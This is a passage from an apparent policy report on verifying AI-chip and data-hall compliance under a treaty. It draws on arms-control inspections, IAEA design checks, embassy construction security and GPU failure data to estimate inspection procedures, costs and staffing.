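None of the size rules would work at a data hall's loading dock. A full rack with 72 accelerators is a little over two meters tall, which is below even Magna's 3.25-meter limit. A memory card that can hold a terabyte is 15 millimeters long, about a thousandth of the Votkinsk threshold, and any limit low enough to catch it would also catch screws.

Rules for declaring shipments transfer much better to data halls. The 1989 memorandum has a detailed procedure for goods going in, because the Soviet Union wanted to be sure the inspectors' equipment contained no spying devices. The inspecting country had to send an inventory at least ten days ahead, listing each package's weight, dimensions and contents and where each major item would be installed. After the cargo was examined at the airport, both countries sealed it. At the site, they checked the seals together,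 opened the containers and signed a joint inventory before anyone could install the equipment.

The same steps would work for an operator's accelerators, with the roles reversed. The two sides could examine new racks at the factory or a warehouse and seal them there, so staff at the dock would only have to check the seals and the list. Ten days' notice is too long for urgent repairs, but the operator could keep a locked stock of spare parts that the verifier had already checked. The size of that stock would depend on how many parts the operator swaps.

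Serial numbers can serve the same purpose as START's unique identifiers. They let the verifier confirm that each part going in matches the list, and that a failed accelerator leaves when its replacement arrives. Labels are easy to copy or move, so the verifier would also want to read the number stored in the chip, preferably with the cryptographic attestation that some processors support. Smuggled chips would not be on the list, so someone has to open or scan boxes to find them.

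Weighing can reveal an extra accelerator card more easily in a small box than in a large one. The 1989 memorandum allowed measurements to differ from the declared figure by up to 3 percent. For a 1,400-kilogram rack, that is 42 kilograms, the weight of 35 accelerator cards at 1.2 kilograms each. A scale accurate to 0.1 percent would cut this to about one card, but the weight of packaging and leftover coolant could easily vary by more than that. In a 15-kilogram box of fans, an extra card would add 8 percent to the weight.

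Telling an accelerator from an ordinary network card by X-ray would be harder than CargoScan's task of measuring one length in a known kind of object, because both are circuit boards with metal heat sinks. X-rays should still work well on cargo that ought to contain no large circuit boards, such as pipes, filters or office chairs. For electronics, a computer could compare each image with one of a part that both sides had already examined and display only "match" or "no match". That would limit what the verifier learned about custom hardware. Similarly, under the memorandum, any imaging machine at Magna would have needed design features that stopped it from showing agreed parts of a missile.

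The operator would then need to trust the scanner. The Americans brought three identical portable radiation detectors for the inspectors, and the Soviet side picked one to buy and keep. Soviet experts could study that detector at leisure, while the other two went into storage for use in inspections. An operator could likewise pick one of several identical scanners or scales to study, which would give it some assurance that the verifier had not hidden a transmitter in the others.

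Opening packages at random is the best replacement for the eight canister viewings a year, but how well it works depends on how a cheater packs the chips. Suppose inspectors open 5 percent of packages and always recognize an undeclared accelerator. If 500 chips arrive eight to a box, inspectors have a 96 percent chance of opening at least one of the 63 boxes. If the chips arrive in seven full racks, the chance falls to 30 percent. Inspectors should therefore check every rack and use random checks only for smaller packages.

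### What goes out

One-way lanes would separate deliveries from waste, with deliveries entering at one dock and waste leaving from another. Nobody could then send a crate back out by claiming that it had just arrived, or slip a new part into the hall from a cart of old ones. Because the lanes rely on walls and doors, they work for small objects as well as large ones. They work only if people go through a separate search, because a technician can carry a card or a drive in a coat.

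Outgoing storage is the hardest part. Inspectors can use scales, serial numbers and X-rays to check that a drive is the one declared, but not to tell whether somebody has copied model weights onto it. Quarantine gives the two sides time to investigate, as they did with the railcar in March 1990, but it doesn't remove the data. Drives should therefore stay in the hall until both sides have watched a machine shred them, which means the operator could no longer return faulty ones to the manufacturer.

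Failed accelerators are less dangerous because their main memory loses its contents without power. But many circuit boards carry small permanent memory chips for their built-in software. These chips could hold a password or a fragment of a model, so technicians would have to remove them or the operator would have to scrap the board.

A dock that used all the surviving checks might treat goods as follows.

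| Goods | Treatment |
|---|---|
| New racks and servers | Advance list, joint seals, serial numbers, every unit opened |
| Spare accelerators | Same checks, then a locked store; one leaves for each one installed |
| Small electronic parts | Weight, X-ray comparison with a reference part, random opening |
| Pipes, filters and furniture | X-ray for any circuit board, random opening |
| Failed accelerators | Serial number, removal of permanent memory, then release |
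| Drives and other storage | Quarantine and shredding on site; nothing leaves intact |
| Packaging and rubbish | Flattened or crushed, then X-rayed |

The staffing is plausible. Four people on duty around the clock, as at Votkinsk in its first weeks, could handle about 575 packages a day if they worked in pairs, spent five minutes on each package and did nothing else. A resident team of 30 at an assumed $300,000 a person would cost $9 million a year. The 170,000 accelerators planned for Batam would cost about $5.3 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, so the team would add less than 0.2 percent of that each year.

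That money would give a decent chance of catching someone who tried to bring in hundreds of chips through the dock, but much less protection against one person leaving with a memory card. A guard trying to stop that theft would have to search everyone's pockets, a kind of search the Votkinsk inspectors never had to do.

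## Inspection of construction: does the building match its declared plans?

Guards can check only what passes through the openings they know about. If the builders of a data hall left an unlisted fiber duct or a room behind a false wall, the guards may never notice. The IAEA addresses the same risk at nuclear plants through design information verification. Its inspectors receive the plans early, visit during construction, and return throughout the plant's life to check that the plant still matches the plans.

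### How the IAEA checks a building

In 1992, the IAEA's board called on governments to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. The operator answers a questionnaire about the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, and about how nuclear material will move through it and be measured and contained. According to Durst, Metcalf and colleagues (2009) in *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*, inspectors use the answers to plan checks for each stage of the plant's life. They also list the equipment the plant needs for its declared work, so that they can recognize later changes. Then they go to the site with tape measures, laser distance meters and the operator's drawings.

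Much of the work is looking for space that is not on the drawings. Inspectors measure the building inside and out, compare it with similar plants, and closely examine basements, mezzanines, pipe trenches and connecting corridors. They usually verify the site layout during construction, because doing so later is harder.

Inspectors at Rokkasho began in the mid-1990s by reading drawings at the owner's office in Tokyo. When digging started in 1996, they checked the depth of the excavations before the builders poured the concrete, since many of the buildings would have up to four basement levels. They visited about every three months at first, then monthly once the builders were installing pipes and tanks.

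From 2002, a laser scanner did much of what inspectors had done with sketch pads and Polaroid cameras. It sweeps an infrared beam around a room and uses the reflections to build a three-dimensional model accurate to about a millimeter, typically in under five minutes. When inspectors rescan the room on a later visit, software highlights changes as small as a centimeter.

The scanner can't see through solid objects, so scaffolding and tarpaulins blocked its view, and crowded rooms needed scans from several corners. Combining those scans took inspectors longer than they had expected, and many of them had no training in reading engineering drawings. The scanner also can't look inside concrete. The IAEA had tried ground-penetrating radar for buried objects, but the images were often hard to interpret and depended heavily on the soil. Durst and colleagues wanted a version that could find pipes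 inside concrete, but it still needed development.

Inspectors recheck the design at least once a year, but each repeat visit covers only some of the original checks. Inspectors at the Onkalo repository for spent fuel in Finland use a quicker method, described in *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025). They scan each section of tunnel after excavation and add the scan to a reference model. Later they go through the tunnels with mobile scanners and look for differences from the model.

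It is hard to tell how many violations these checks would catch. The faulty sleeves discovered in a measuring tank at Rokkasho were an honest mistake. A clearer success came in January 2023 at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, where inspectors on an unannounced visit found two cascades connected in a way that differed substantially from Iran's declaration. Inspectors clearly failed at Tuwaitha, where they missed Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings.

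### The Moscow embassy

The US embassy in Moscow shows how expensive it can be to inspect a building too late. The American and Soviet governments agreed in 1969 to exchange sites for new embassies, and in 1972 they settled the terms of construction. The Americans accepted prefabricated Soviet parts. *The Great Gaffe*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a former member of the Senate Intelligence Committee later said this in effect made the KGB, the Soviet security service, the prime contractor.

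Construction in Moscow began in 1979. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) contrasts how the two governments supervised their sites.

| | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site | Cast elsewhere, with no American supervision |
| Supervisors | About 30 for 100 workers | 20 to 30 for 600 to 800 workers |
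| Materials | All inspected on site before use | Less exacting inspection, to keep up the pace of work |
| Plans | Rooms marked only as "office area" | Almost every office identified by name |
| Cameras | Inside and outside the buildings | Installed, but quickly disabled by "mishaps" |

American officials expected the KGB to plant listening devices and had warnings as early as 1979 that it was doing so. "We had a strategy for finding it," Robert Lamb, the State Department's head of diplomatic security, told Congress in 1987, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. Intelligence agencies had thought they could neutralize any device they found.

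They had underestimated the builders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) recounts how Soviet workers turned steel reinforcing bars into transmitters and hid devices where beams were welded together. They also threw wrenches, pipes and unconnected diodes into the concrete to confuse metal detectors and electronic scanners. There were signs of extensive bugging by 1982, but work continued until August 1985, when the building was 65 percent complete, and the search began in earnest only after work stopped. Two years later, Senator William Cohen said in The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel* that experts needed another two to five years to determine whether they could neutralize the devices.

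The National Bureau of Standards had examined the same building for structural defects. It found several and estimated that repairs would cost about $1.5 million at Washington prices and take less than a year. Engineers could test whether a wall was sound, but no comparable test could show that it had nothing hidden in it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended demolition.

In December 1991, the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, unexpectedly gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugging system in the new embassy building. Strauss replied that people would assume the KGB had kept back a quarter of the devices. Bakatin may have handed over everything, but the Americans could not check, so the plans did not make the building usable. They demolished and replaced the top floors, using contractors with top secret clearances and materials that armed guards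 escorted into Russia, and used the lower floors for public business. The embassy opened in 2000 and cost more than $370 million.

A foreign verifier at an AI data hall would be in a similar position to the Americans in Moscow, because the other side would own the site, hire the workers and order the concrete. A hidden room full of accelerators is much easier to find than a microphone because it is large and hot, but a fiber cast into a floor slab is about as hard to find as the bugs were. So the verifier would want to see every duct before the builders cover it, and to have an inspector at the factory if the builders use precast panels.

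### The rules for secure American buildings

A law Congress passed in December 1987, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the secretary of state to certify the security of any overseas construction project for classified work before construction begins. If construction had already begun when the law took effect, the secretary had to certify the project before anyone moved in. By 1994, State Department rules treated building materials as secure only while cleared US citizens or approved devices continuously controlled them (U.S. Department of State, 1994).

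The most detailed rules cover sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms and buildings where the US government handles intelligence secrets. Under the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the construction manual for SCIFs, a security manager must have an approved plan before anyone awards the building contract. Specially trained construction surveillance technicians then watch workers who lack clearances. They start when construction of the SCIF or installation of the main utilities begins, whichever comes first. In countries where the threat of spying is high, they start sooner if builders are working on adjacent public areas. At many overseas sites, only cleared Americans may close up the walls.

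The manual also covers the openings that worry a data hall verifier. Electricity should enter at a single point. Builders must keep holes in the perimeter to a minimum and must fill and cap any conduits they add for future use.

These rules are designed for a government building for itself. *ICS 705-1* requires surveillance technicians only outside the United States, and only when the contractors lack security clearances. A foreign verifier would need its own technicians on site even if the contractors were cleared, because a clearance from the operator's government would not reassure a rival.

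If the verifier followed the Soviet practice in Washington of 30 supervisors for every 100 workers, a site with 1,000 workers would need 300 supervisors. At $300,000 each per year, they would cost $90 million a year, or about 1.7 percent of the $5.3 billion estimated for the Batam accelerators. The American ratio in Moscow would require only 25 to 50 people, but that ratio failed. The verifier could save money by sending most of its people only while the builders are laying ducts, pouring concrete and closing walls.

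Security engineers have begun to adapt the SCIF rules to AI. In their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that walls, floor and ceiling form an enclosure without gaps, and that pipes, ducts and power lines pass through it without creating any. They want AI companies to be able to switch to this level of security within six months of deciding to, but warn that companies have to plan the buildings years ahead because they can't retrofit them at short notice. The standard is meant to prevent theft, but the same enclosure would also serve to convince a foreign government if the verifier had watched its construction.

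### What an AI hall's declaration would contain

A declaration for a data hall could follow the IAEA's questionnaire, with computing equipment in place of nuclear material.

| Declared item | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|
| Floor plan, including basements and roof | Measurements inside and out; laser scans |
| Rack positions and maximum power of each rack | Count of racks; power and cooling connections at each position |
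| Power feeds, transformers and generators | Meters; comparison with what the racks can use |
| Cooling loops, pumps and chillers | Water flow and temperature; comparison with power |
| Fiber entries and cable routes | Visits before the ducts are covered; count of fibers at each end |
| Spare conduits and pipe connections | Caps and seals; photographs from the construction stage |

The declared items constrain one another. A working rack takes up floor space, draws electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat that the cooling system must remove. An operator who wants to hide racks therefore has to falsify several parts of the declaration consistently.

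A detailed floor plan can help a spy, as the Americans found when they labeled their embassy offices. An operator could follow the Soviet example and mark rooms only as "computing" or "storage", which is enough to compare their size, power and cooling. The remaining details could be protected as they were at Rokkasho, where inspectors kept the drawings in an office at the plant under joint seal and Japanese authorities made sure nobody removed the hard disk with the laser scans.

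### Finding a hidden room

Suppose an operator declares 60 racks in one building, each using up to 140 kilowatts. The chillers have a separate supply. Fans, lights and electrical losses add 5 percent, so the building should never draw more than 60 × 140 × 1.05 = 8,820 kilowatts, or about 8.8 megawatts. During an inspection, the meter on the building's main feed shows 11.0 megawatts.

The meter might be faulty, so the inspectors check the cooling water. The heat it carries away is

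Q = m × c × ΔT,

where m is the flow in kilograms per second, c is the heat capacity of water (4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius), and ΔT is the rise in temperature. They measure 263 kilograms per second, warming by 10 degrees, which comes to 11.0 megawatts. Both instruments show 2.2 megawatts more than the declared racks can use. That is enough for about 15 extra racks, or nearly 1,100 accelerators at 72 per rack.

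Inspectors can use the same figures to locate the undeclared racks. The declared racks need only 211 kilograms of water per second at full load, so about 52 must be going somewhere else, and the inspectors can follow the pipes to find out where. They also measure the outside of the building at 60 by 40 meters, or 2,400 square meters, while the rooms and walls on the floor plan add up to 2,330. The missing 70 square meters would hold 15 racks and the aisles between them. An infrared camera, which *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* lists among the IAEA's existing tools, might show a warm wall where the plan shows nothing behind it.

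A careful cheater would run the declared racks below full power to keep the building's total, including the hidden racks, under 8.8 megawatts. Inspectors can counter this by metering each row and comparing the sum with the main feed, which would include the hidden racks' power when the row meters do not. Metering each building separately also improves accuracy, since a 2 percent error would hide one or two racks here but almost 50 on a 360-megawatt campus with a single meter.

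The best time for such a test is before the hall opens, when the operator has to run the power and cooling at full load anyway. *Use of process monitoring for verifying facility design of large-scale reprocessing plants* summarizes a similar project from the 1990s, by the IAEA's American supporters, on checking a plant's design with data from its trial runs. Measuring power and cooling won't reveal an empty room that the operator plans to fill later, or an optical fiber, which uses almost no electricity.

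### What satellites can confirm

The meters would miss a hidden room with its own generators and chillers, but that equipment is usually outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what an outsider can learn about two sites from satellite images.

Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed the disturbed earth. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but later said an initial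 phase would be complete in December 2026.

The second site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Images showed three electrical substations. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one of them, and the third was about the same size, which suggested another 150 megawatts. The utility later confirmed this. Analysts can also estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units. For Colossus, this gave 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The estimate is roughly right, but its range is 300 megawatts wide, enough to power more than 140,000 GPUs at 2.1 kilowatts each.

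Counting large objects worked better. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered airplane in April 2025 showed 35. Turbines can also be counted in satellite images. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from that October showed 12.

These comparisons are a good reason not to accept an operator's announcements as a declaration. But satellite photographs can't show racks, indoor chillers or chips once the roof is on. Baker and colleagues class the photographs as a less robust supplement to their six layers of verification. They are most informative during construction, when an image of the open foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders plan to install.

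### Halls that open in stages, and halls that already exist

Operators often start using one hall while they build the next. At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists found signs that construction continued after the site opened. This makes a verifier's job harder, because builders bring trucks, cable and unfamiliar people close to a hall that is supposed to be sealed.

For renovations, the SCIF manual requires barriers that keep construction workers away from the people doing secret work and stop them from seeing it. A data campus could do the same and add a separate gate for construction and a sealed wall between the finished hall and the unfinished one. Inspectors could add each hall to a reference model when it is ready, as they do with the tunnels at Onkalo. They would have to inspect shared pipes and ducts before anyone connected them, and scan the dividing wall again before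 the new hall opened.

Halls built before an agreement are harder to check, and any treaty signed in the next few years would start with many of them. Inspectors could still measure the rooms, compare power with cooling, and buy old satellite images of the construction. That should be enough to find a large hidden room in use, but it would not rule out extra fiber under the floor.

When a SCIF overseas expands into an area that has not been under adequate control, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires "maximum demolition" of the new space first. Few operators would do this to a working data hall. They might agree to something narrower, such as cutting and filling every existing duct and bringing all fiber in through one new opening that inspectors had watched from the start. Any old fiber that nobody had found would still be there, so a verifier worried about stolen model weights might insist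 that the operator move the most sensitive work to a new hall.

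## Operating data: repairs, part swaps and visitors in a running hall

After inspectors have checked a building and counted its contents, the operator starts changing it. Accelerators fail, optical plugs collect dust, and newer hardware arrives. Because seals work best on things that stay closed, the verifier needs to know how often these changes happen.

### How often equipment fails

Most public data comes from companies that train large models. Training runs thousands of accelerators in step, so one failure can stop them all, and the companies count these interruptions carefully. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best-known figures, from a Meta training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of the stops were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and 58.7 percent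 to the GPUs.

Meta has since published data from a job on about 32,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 9 a day for the whole job. At the same rate, a hall of 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 a day. The table shows the main physical causes among the 678 interruptions.

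| Part | Interruptions | Share | Same rate in a hall of 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% | 6.6 a day |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections, including some GPUs and drives | 122 | 18.0% | 5.2 a day |
| GPU computing circuits | 50 | 7.4% | 2.1 a day |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% | 1.5 a day |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% | 1.3 a day |
| Cooling | 2 | 0.3% | One every 12 days |

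Faulty computing circuits used to be the most common problem. Salpekar and colleagues say Meta reduced them by fixing specific faults and quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs, which left memory as the main problem. Jha, Narayanaswami and colleagues studied 1,056 GPUs in an AI system called Delta over two and a half years and found that the newer H100s had memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s.

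Failure rates vary a lot between clusters, and over time within one cluster. At the Llama 3 rate, a hall of 100,000 GPUs would have 47 unexpected interruptions a day. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days. At that rate, the hall would have 61 a day, although 17 failures is a small sample. On one of the Meta clusters in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, or 31 to 219 a day in the 100,000-GPU hall. Causes of the swings included a driver bug, a few servers with bad network links, and a new health check that took servers out of service.

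Scaling up the failure rate of a smaller cluster may also underestimate failures in a larger one. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day, which is nearly three times what their own 32,000-GPU rate implies. A verifier therefore can't treat a month with unusually many repairs as evidence of cheating.

### How many faults need a technician

Software can deal with most faults without anyone entering the hall. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large deployment in which automation resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. Ten of the 17 failures in Lablup's cluster had Nvidia error codes, and the recommended response to each code was a restart or a reset. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) counts 63,253 GPU errors on Delta, far more than the machine has GPUs, so most of them can't have led to a replacement.

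Several interruptions can also come from one bad machine. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted calculations to just seven servers.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, removes suspect machines from a job first and diagnoses them later. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months, including 9,582 deliberate restarts. Only 311 of the incidents were classed as GPU memory errors, unavailable GPUs or disk faults. That count understates the hardware problems, because nearly 20,000 other incidents were general GPU errors, which either faulty hardware or faulty code could cause.

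Companies rarely publish how many accelerators they physically replace, so a verifier has to estimate. If every GPU fault in the Llama 3 run had led to a replacement, Meta would have replaced about 10 percent of its GPUs a year. The same calculation for the 32,000-GPU job, counting only faults in the GPUs' memory, circuits and temperature control, gives 3.3 percent a year. Resets fix some faults without a replacement, which lowers the true figures, but neither calculation includes GPUs that failed while they were outside the training job.

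Hoffman and Smith (2026), two Nvidia engineers, give a similar figure in the summary of their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*. They say that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01 percent guarantees a failure every day. If that is a daily rate, it comes to 3.65 percent a year.

At a replacement rate of 5 percent a year, a hall of 100,000 accelerators would need 5,000 replacements, or about 14 a day. A range of 3.3 to 10 percent gives between 9 and 28 a day. Older hardware could fail much more often. GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model. *GATE* uses an annual failure rate of about 30 percent, which would mean 82 replacements a day in the same hall.

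### Cables, contractors and new hardware

Network links add to the repair work, but published figures differ on how much. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in under half an hour, or about 55 failures a day, assuming each link lasts five years on average. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, in which 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month. At that rate, the average link would last about 146 years, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one such link each would have about two failures a day. The measured rate is better evidence than the assumed one, although it leaves out links between switches and links that fail briefly and recover.

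Cable faults need hands-on repair more often than GPU faults do. Technicians unplug optical transceivers, the modules that convert electrical signals to light, then plug them back in or clean dust off the fibers. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the need for this kind of work a severe obstacle to training AI in a sealed capsule. The work should also worry a verifier looking for hidden links more than a GPU swap does, because it gives the technician a legitimate reason to handle fibers.

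Cooling caused only two of Meta's 678 interruptions, but a cooling system can need repair before it interrupts a job. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Hardware accounted for 41 percent of the tickets, software for 46 percent, and the facility or its environment for 13 percent. An electrician or plumber fixing a facility fault could carry a memory card, even though they may know nothing about servers.

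*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. If those percentages refer to servers, a hall with 12,500 servers would have between 8 and 21 failures a day.

Even the security equipment requires visits from outsiders. Dunton (2025) says in *Securing Data Centers*, a report for the Security Industry Association, that many operators use five or more security contractors and that suppliers need enough field engineers to respond around the clock. Subcontractors sometimes substitute parts, and nobody notices until something fails. A foreign verifier would need to see both the order and the delivered part, because a substitute camera or door controller could weaken the whole boundary.

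Hardware upgrades could bring in more accelerators than repairs do. Teague and colleagues put the time between GPU generations at 12 to 18 months. If the operator skipped some generations and replaced everything every four years, a hall of 100,000 accelerators would receive 25,000 new ones a year, five times as many as repairs would bring in at a 5 percent failure rate. But they would arrive as about 350 complete racks, roughly one a day, which inspectors could check and seal before delivery. The operator could also replace a whole row at once, and the verifier could then recount it.

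### One swap, step by step

A procedure for a monitored swap could combine nuclear sealing practice, the dock checks developed for missile factories, and recent security proposals for AI.

1. Monitoring software reports that an accelerator has stopped responding. The operator tries a reset, moves the work to a spare server, and logs the error code, location and serial number. The verifier gets the log entry before anyone approaches the rack, so the operator can't invent a reason afterwards.
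2. Two technicians and the verifier's witness enter with a list of their tools. Guards search them on the way in and out.
3. The witness checks that the seal on the server is intact and has the right number. A technician then opens it. If somebody has already broken the seal, the repair stops and an investigation begins.
4. Both technicians stay with the open server. They remove the failed part, and the witness compares its serial number with the register.
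5. The old part goes into a locked quarantine box under a joint seal. If it contains permanent storage, both sides watch a machine destroy that storage before the rest leaves the hall.
6. The technicians take a replacement from a store that the verifier has already inspected. The witness matches it to the register, and once it is running, the chip proves its identity cryptographically if it can.
7. The witness compares the cabling with a reference photograph. The technicians close the server, and the witness fits a new seal and records its number.
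8. Another member of the verifier's team reviews the camera footage against the log, looking for extra people, extra parts or time that nobody has explained.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes some of these precautions. It would require two authorized people at all times in any area with a network path to protected models. Anyone below the highest of five vetting levels, including a vendor's engineer, would have an escort throughout, and the operator would log everything that person did. Each entrance would have a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody could follow an authorized person inside.

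The two-person rule works well against a lone thief, who would have to recruit a colleague. If one technician in 100 were willing to steal, and the operator paired them at random, only about one pair in 10,000 would consist of two thieves. The rule doesn't protect a foreign verifier if the operator has ordered both technicians to cheat. The verifier needs its own witness, but under the SL5 draft's rules that witness is an outsider who needs an escort. One of the technicians could escort the witness, provided this didn't distract from the repair.

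If a monitored swap takes 90 minutes, 14 swaps a day would occupy a witness for 21 hours. That is roughly one post staffed around the clock, or four or five people working ordinary weeks. If all 29 daily interruptions needed a visit, the verifier would need two posts. This is manageable for one hall, but a campus with many halls would need many more people.

A witness can see which part goes in but not whether somebody has altered a chip on its circuit board. The SL5 draft would have operators test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to check that their security features work. That should find a batch of poorly made fakes, but it could easily miss a single well-made one.

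The camera footage may not be useful enough for the last step. Dunton reports that data centers sometimes mount cameras 18 feet up and expect them to recognize faces. Reading a serial number from there would be harder still, so the verifier would need cameras at rack height or one that the witness carries.

### Repair now, later or never

A training run can resume before a technician repairs the failed server. Operators keep warm standbys, which are spare servers already running and ready to take over. Salpekar and colleagues also divided a job on 98,000 GPUs into groups, so that only the group with the fault had to restart. This cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. The failed server can stay where it is, and the operator loses only that server's computing capacity.

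That loss is easy to estimate. The average number of accelerators out of use is

failures per day × average wait in days × accelerators idled by each failure.

The table assumes that 5 percent of 100,000 accelerators fail each year and that each failure idles a tray of four. The waiting times are illustrative.

| Approach | Average wait | Accelerators out of use | Repair visits |
|---|---|---|---|
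| Escorted repair, with parts delivered from outside | 4 days | About 220 (0.2%) | 14 a day |
| Escorted repair, with parts stored inside the boundary | 12 hours | About 27 (0.03%) | 14 a day |
| Weekly batch, with parts stored inside | 3.5 days | About 190 (0.2%) | One session a week |
| Monthly batch, with parts stored inside | 15 days | About 820 (0.8%) | One session a month |
| Failed parts stay in place for a year | 6 months | About 9,400 (9%) | One session a year |

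Doing part swaps in weekly batches looks like the best compromise. It would leave about 190 accelerators idle, worth some $6 million at the 2025 price of an H100, but nobody would have to enter the server area on the other six days. Any movement on those days would be suspicious, so the cameras could use the motion triggers that work well in nuclear stores. Each weekly session would involve about 96 swaps, which would take ten pairs of technicians, each with a witness, about 14 hours at 90 minutes a swap.

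Batches and quick repairs both depend on a store of spare accelerators inside the boundary. A month's supply would be about 410, and 470 would be enough for nearly every month if failures were independent. At $31,250 each, the 470 would cost about $15 million. Since real failure rates can rise severalfold, the operator would want more spares or a procedure for restocking early. The verifier would have to count the spares regularly, because any of them could do undeclared work if somebody plugged it in.

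Leaving failed parts in place has some experimental support. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed, nitrogen-filled capsule on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Teague and colleagues write that less than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen and the absence of people who might bump equipment or pull cables. Fewer visits might therefore mean fewer failures as well as fewer chances to cheat. But the capsule contained no GPUs, and nitrogen does not make optical links more reliable. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and many people have suggested it did so because the hardware was difficult to service and upgrade.

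A failed part disrupts an AI rack more than it did Natick's servers. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) warn in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* that when software ties 72 GPUs closely together, one failure can affect all 72. If every failure idled a whole rack, about 3.5 percent of the hall would be out of use even with weekly repairs. Arfeen and colleagues propose software that lets the group containing the failed GPU keep running with fewer GPUs.

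Another solution is to keep spare GPUs inside the rack. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*, Nvidia recommends running main jobs on 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs and keeping the other eight in reserve or on low-priority work. Technicians can replace a failed tray while the rest of the rack runs.

Eight spare GPUs can cover two failed trays of four GPUs each. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, a rack would average 0.9 GPU failures in three months, and about 6 percent of racks would have three or more. After a year without repairs, about 70 percent would. An operator with these spares could plausibly close a hall for three months, but probably not for a year. At the H100 price, reserving 11 percent of the GPUs in a hall of 100,000 would tie up about $350 million of hardware. A treaty would not add this expense for an operator that would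 follow Nvidia's recommendation anyway.

Better predictions could help operators plan their visits. Sun and colleagues developed software that predicts faults. Its correct warnings typically came 17 to 36 hours ahead, depending on the type of fault. That is enough time to move the work and notify the verifier, but not enough to hold repairs for a weekly batch. The software missed between a fifth and two-thirds of the faults, and many of its warnings were false, including nearly four in five for one kind of power fault. Because false warnings are common, a dishonest operator could invent one as a pretext for opening a healthy server, and the verifier would have trouble proving that it was invented.

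Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Predict, Prioritize* that the exact time of a GPU failure is inherently hard to predict, so operators should rank servers by risk. In a production cluster, the 5 percent of servers ranked riskiest accounted for 64 percent of later failures. If the operator could replace those servers with reliable ones before the verifier sealed the hall, swaps might fall from 14 a day to about five. Lablup similarly found that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

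New halls could be designed to need fewer visits. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, outline an AI facility with very few people on site, restricted deliveries, fixed software and no outside network. In exchange, they accept delays and intermittent service. This might suit a training run that can pause, but a company serving customers all day would find it much harder to accept.

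If a pipe bursts or a rack catches fire, people have to go in immediately, perhaps before a witness arrives. The parties could agree in advance that cameras keep recording, the operator isolates the area as soon as it is safe, and inspectors then count everything in it again. Without such a rule, entering the hall in a real emergency would look like a violation, and the operator could stage an emergency to hide one.

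### Checking a sample afterwards

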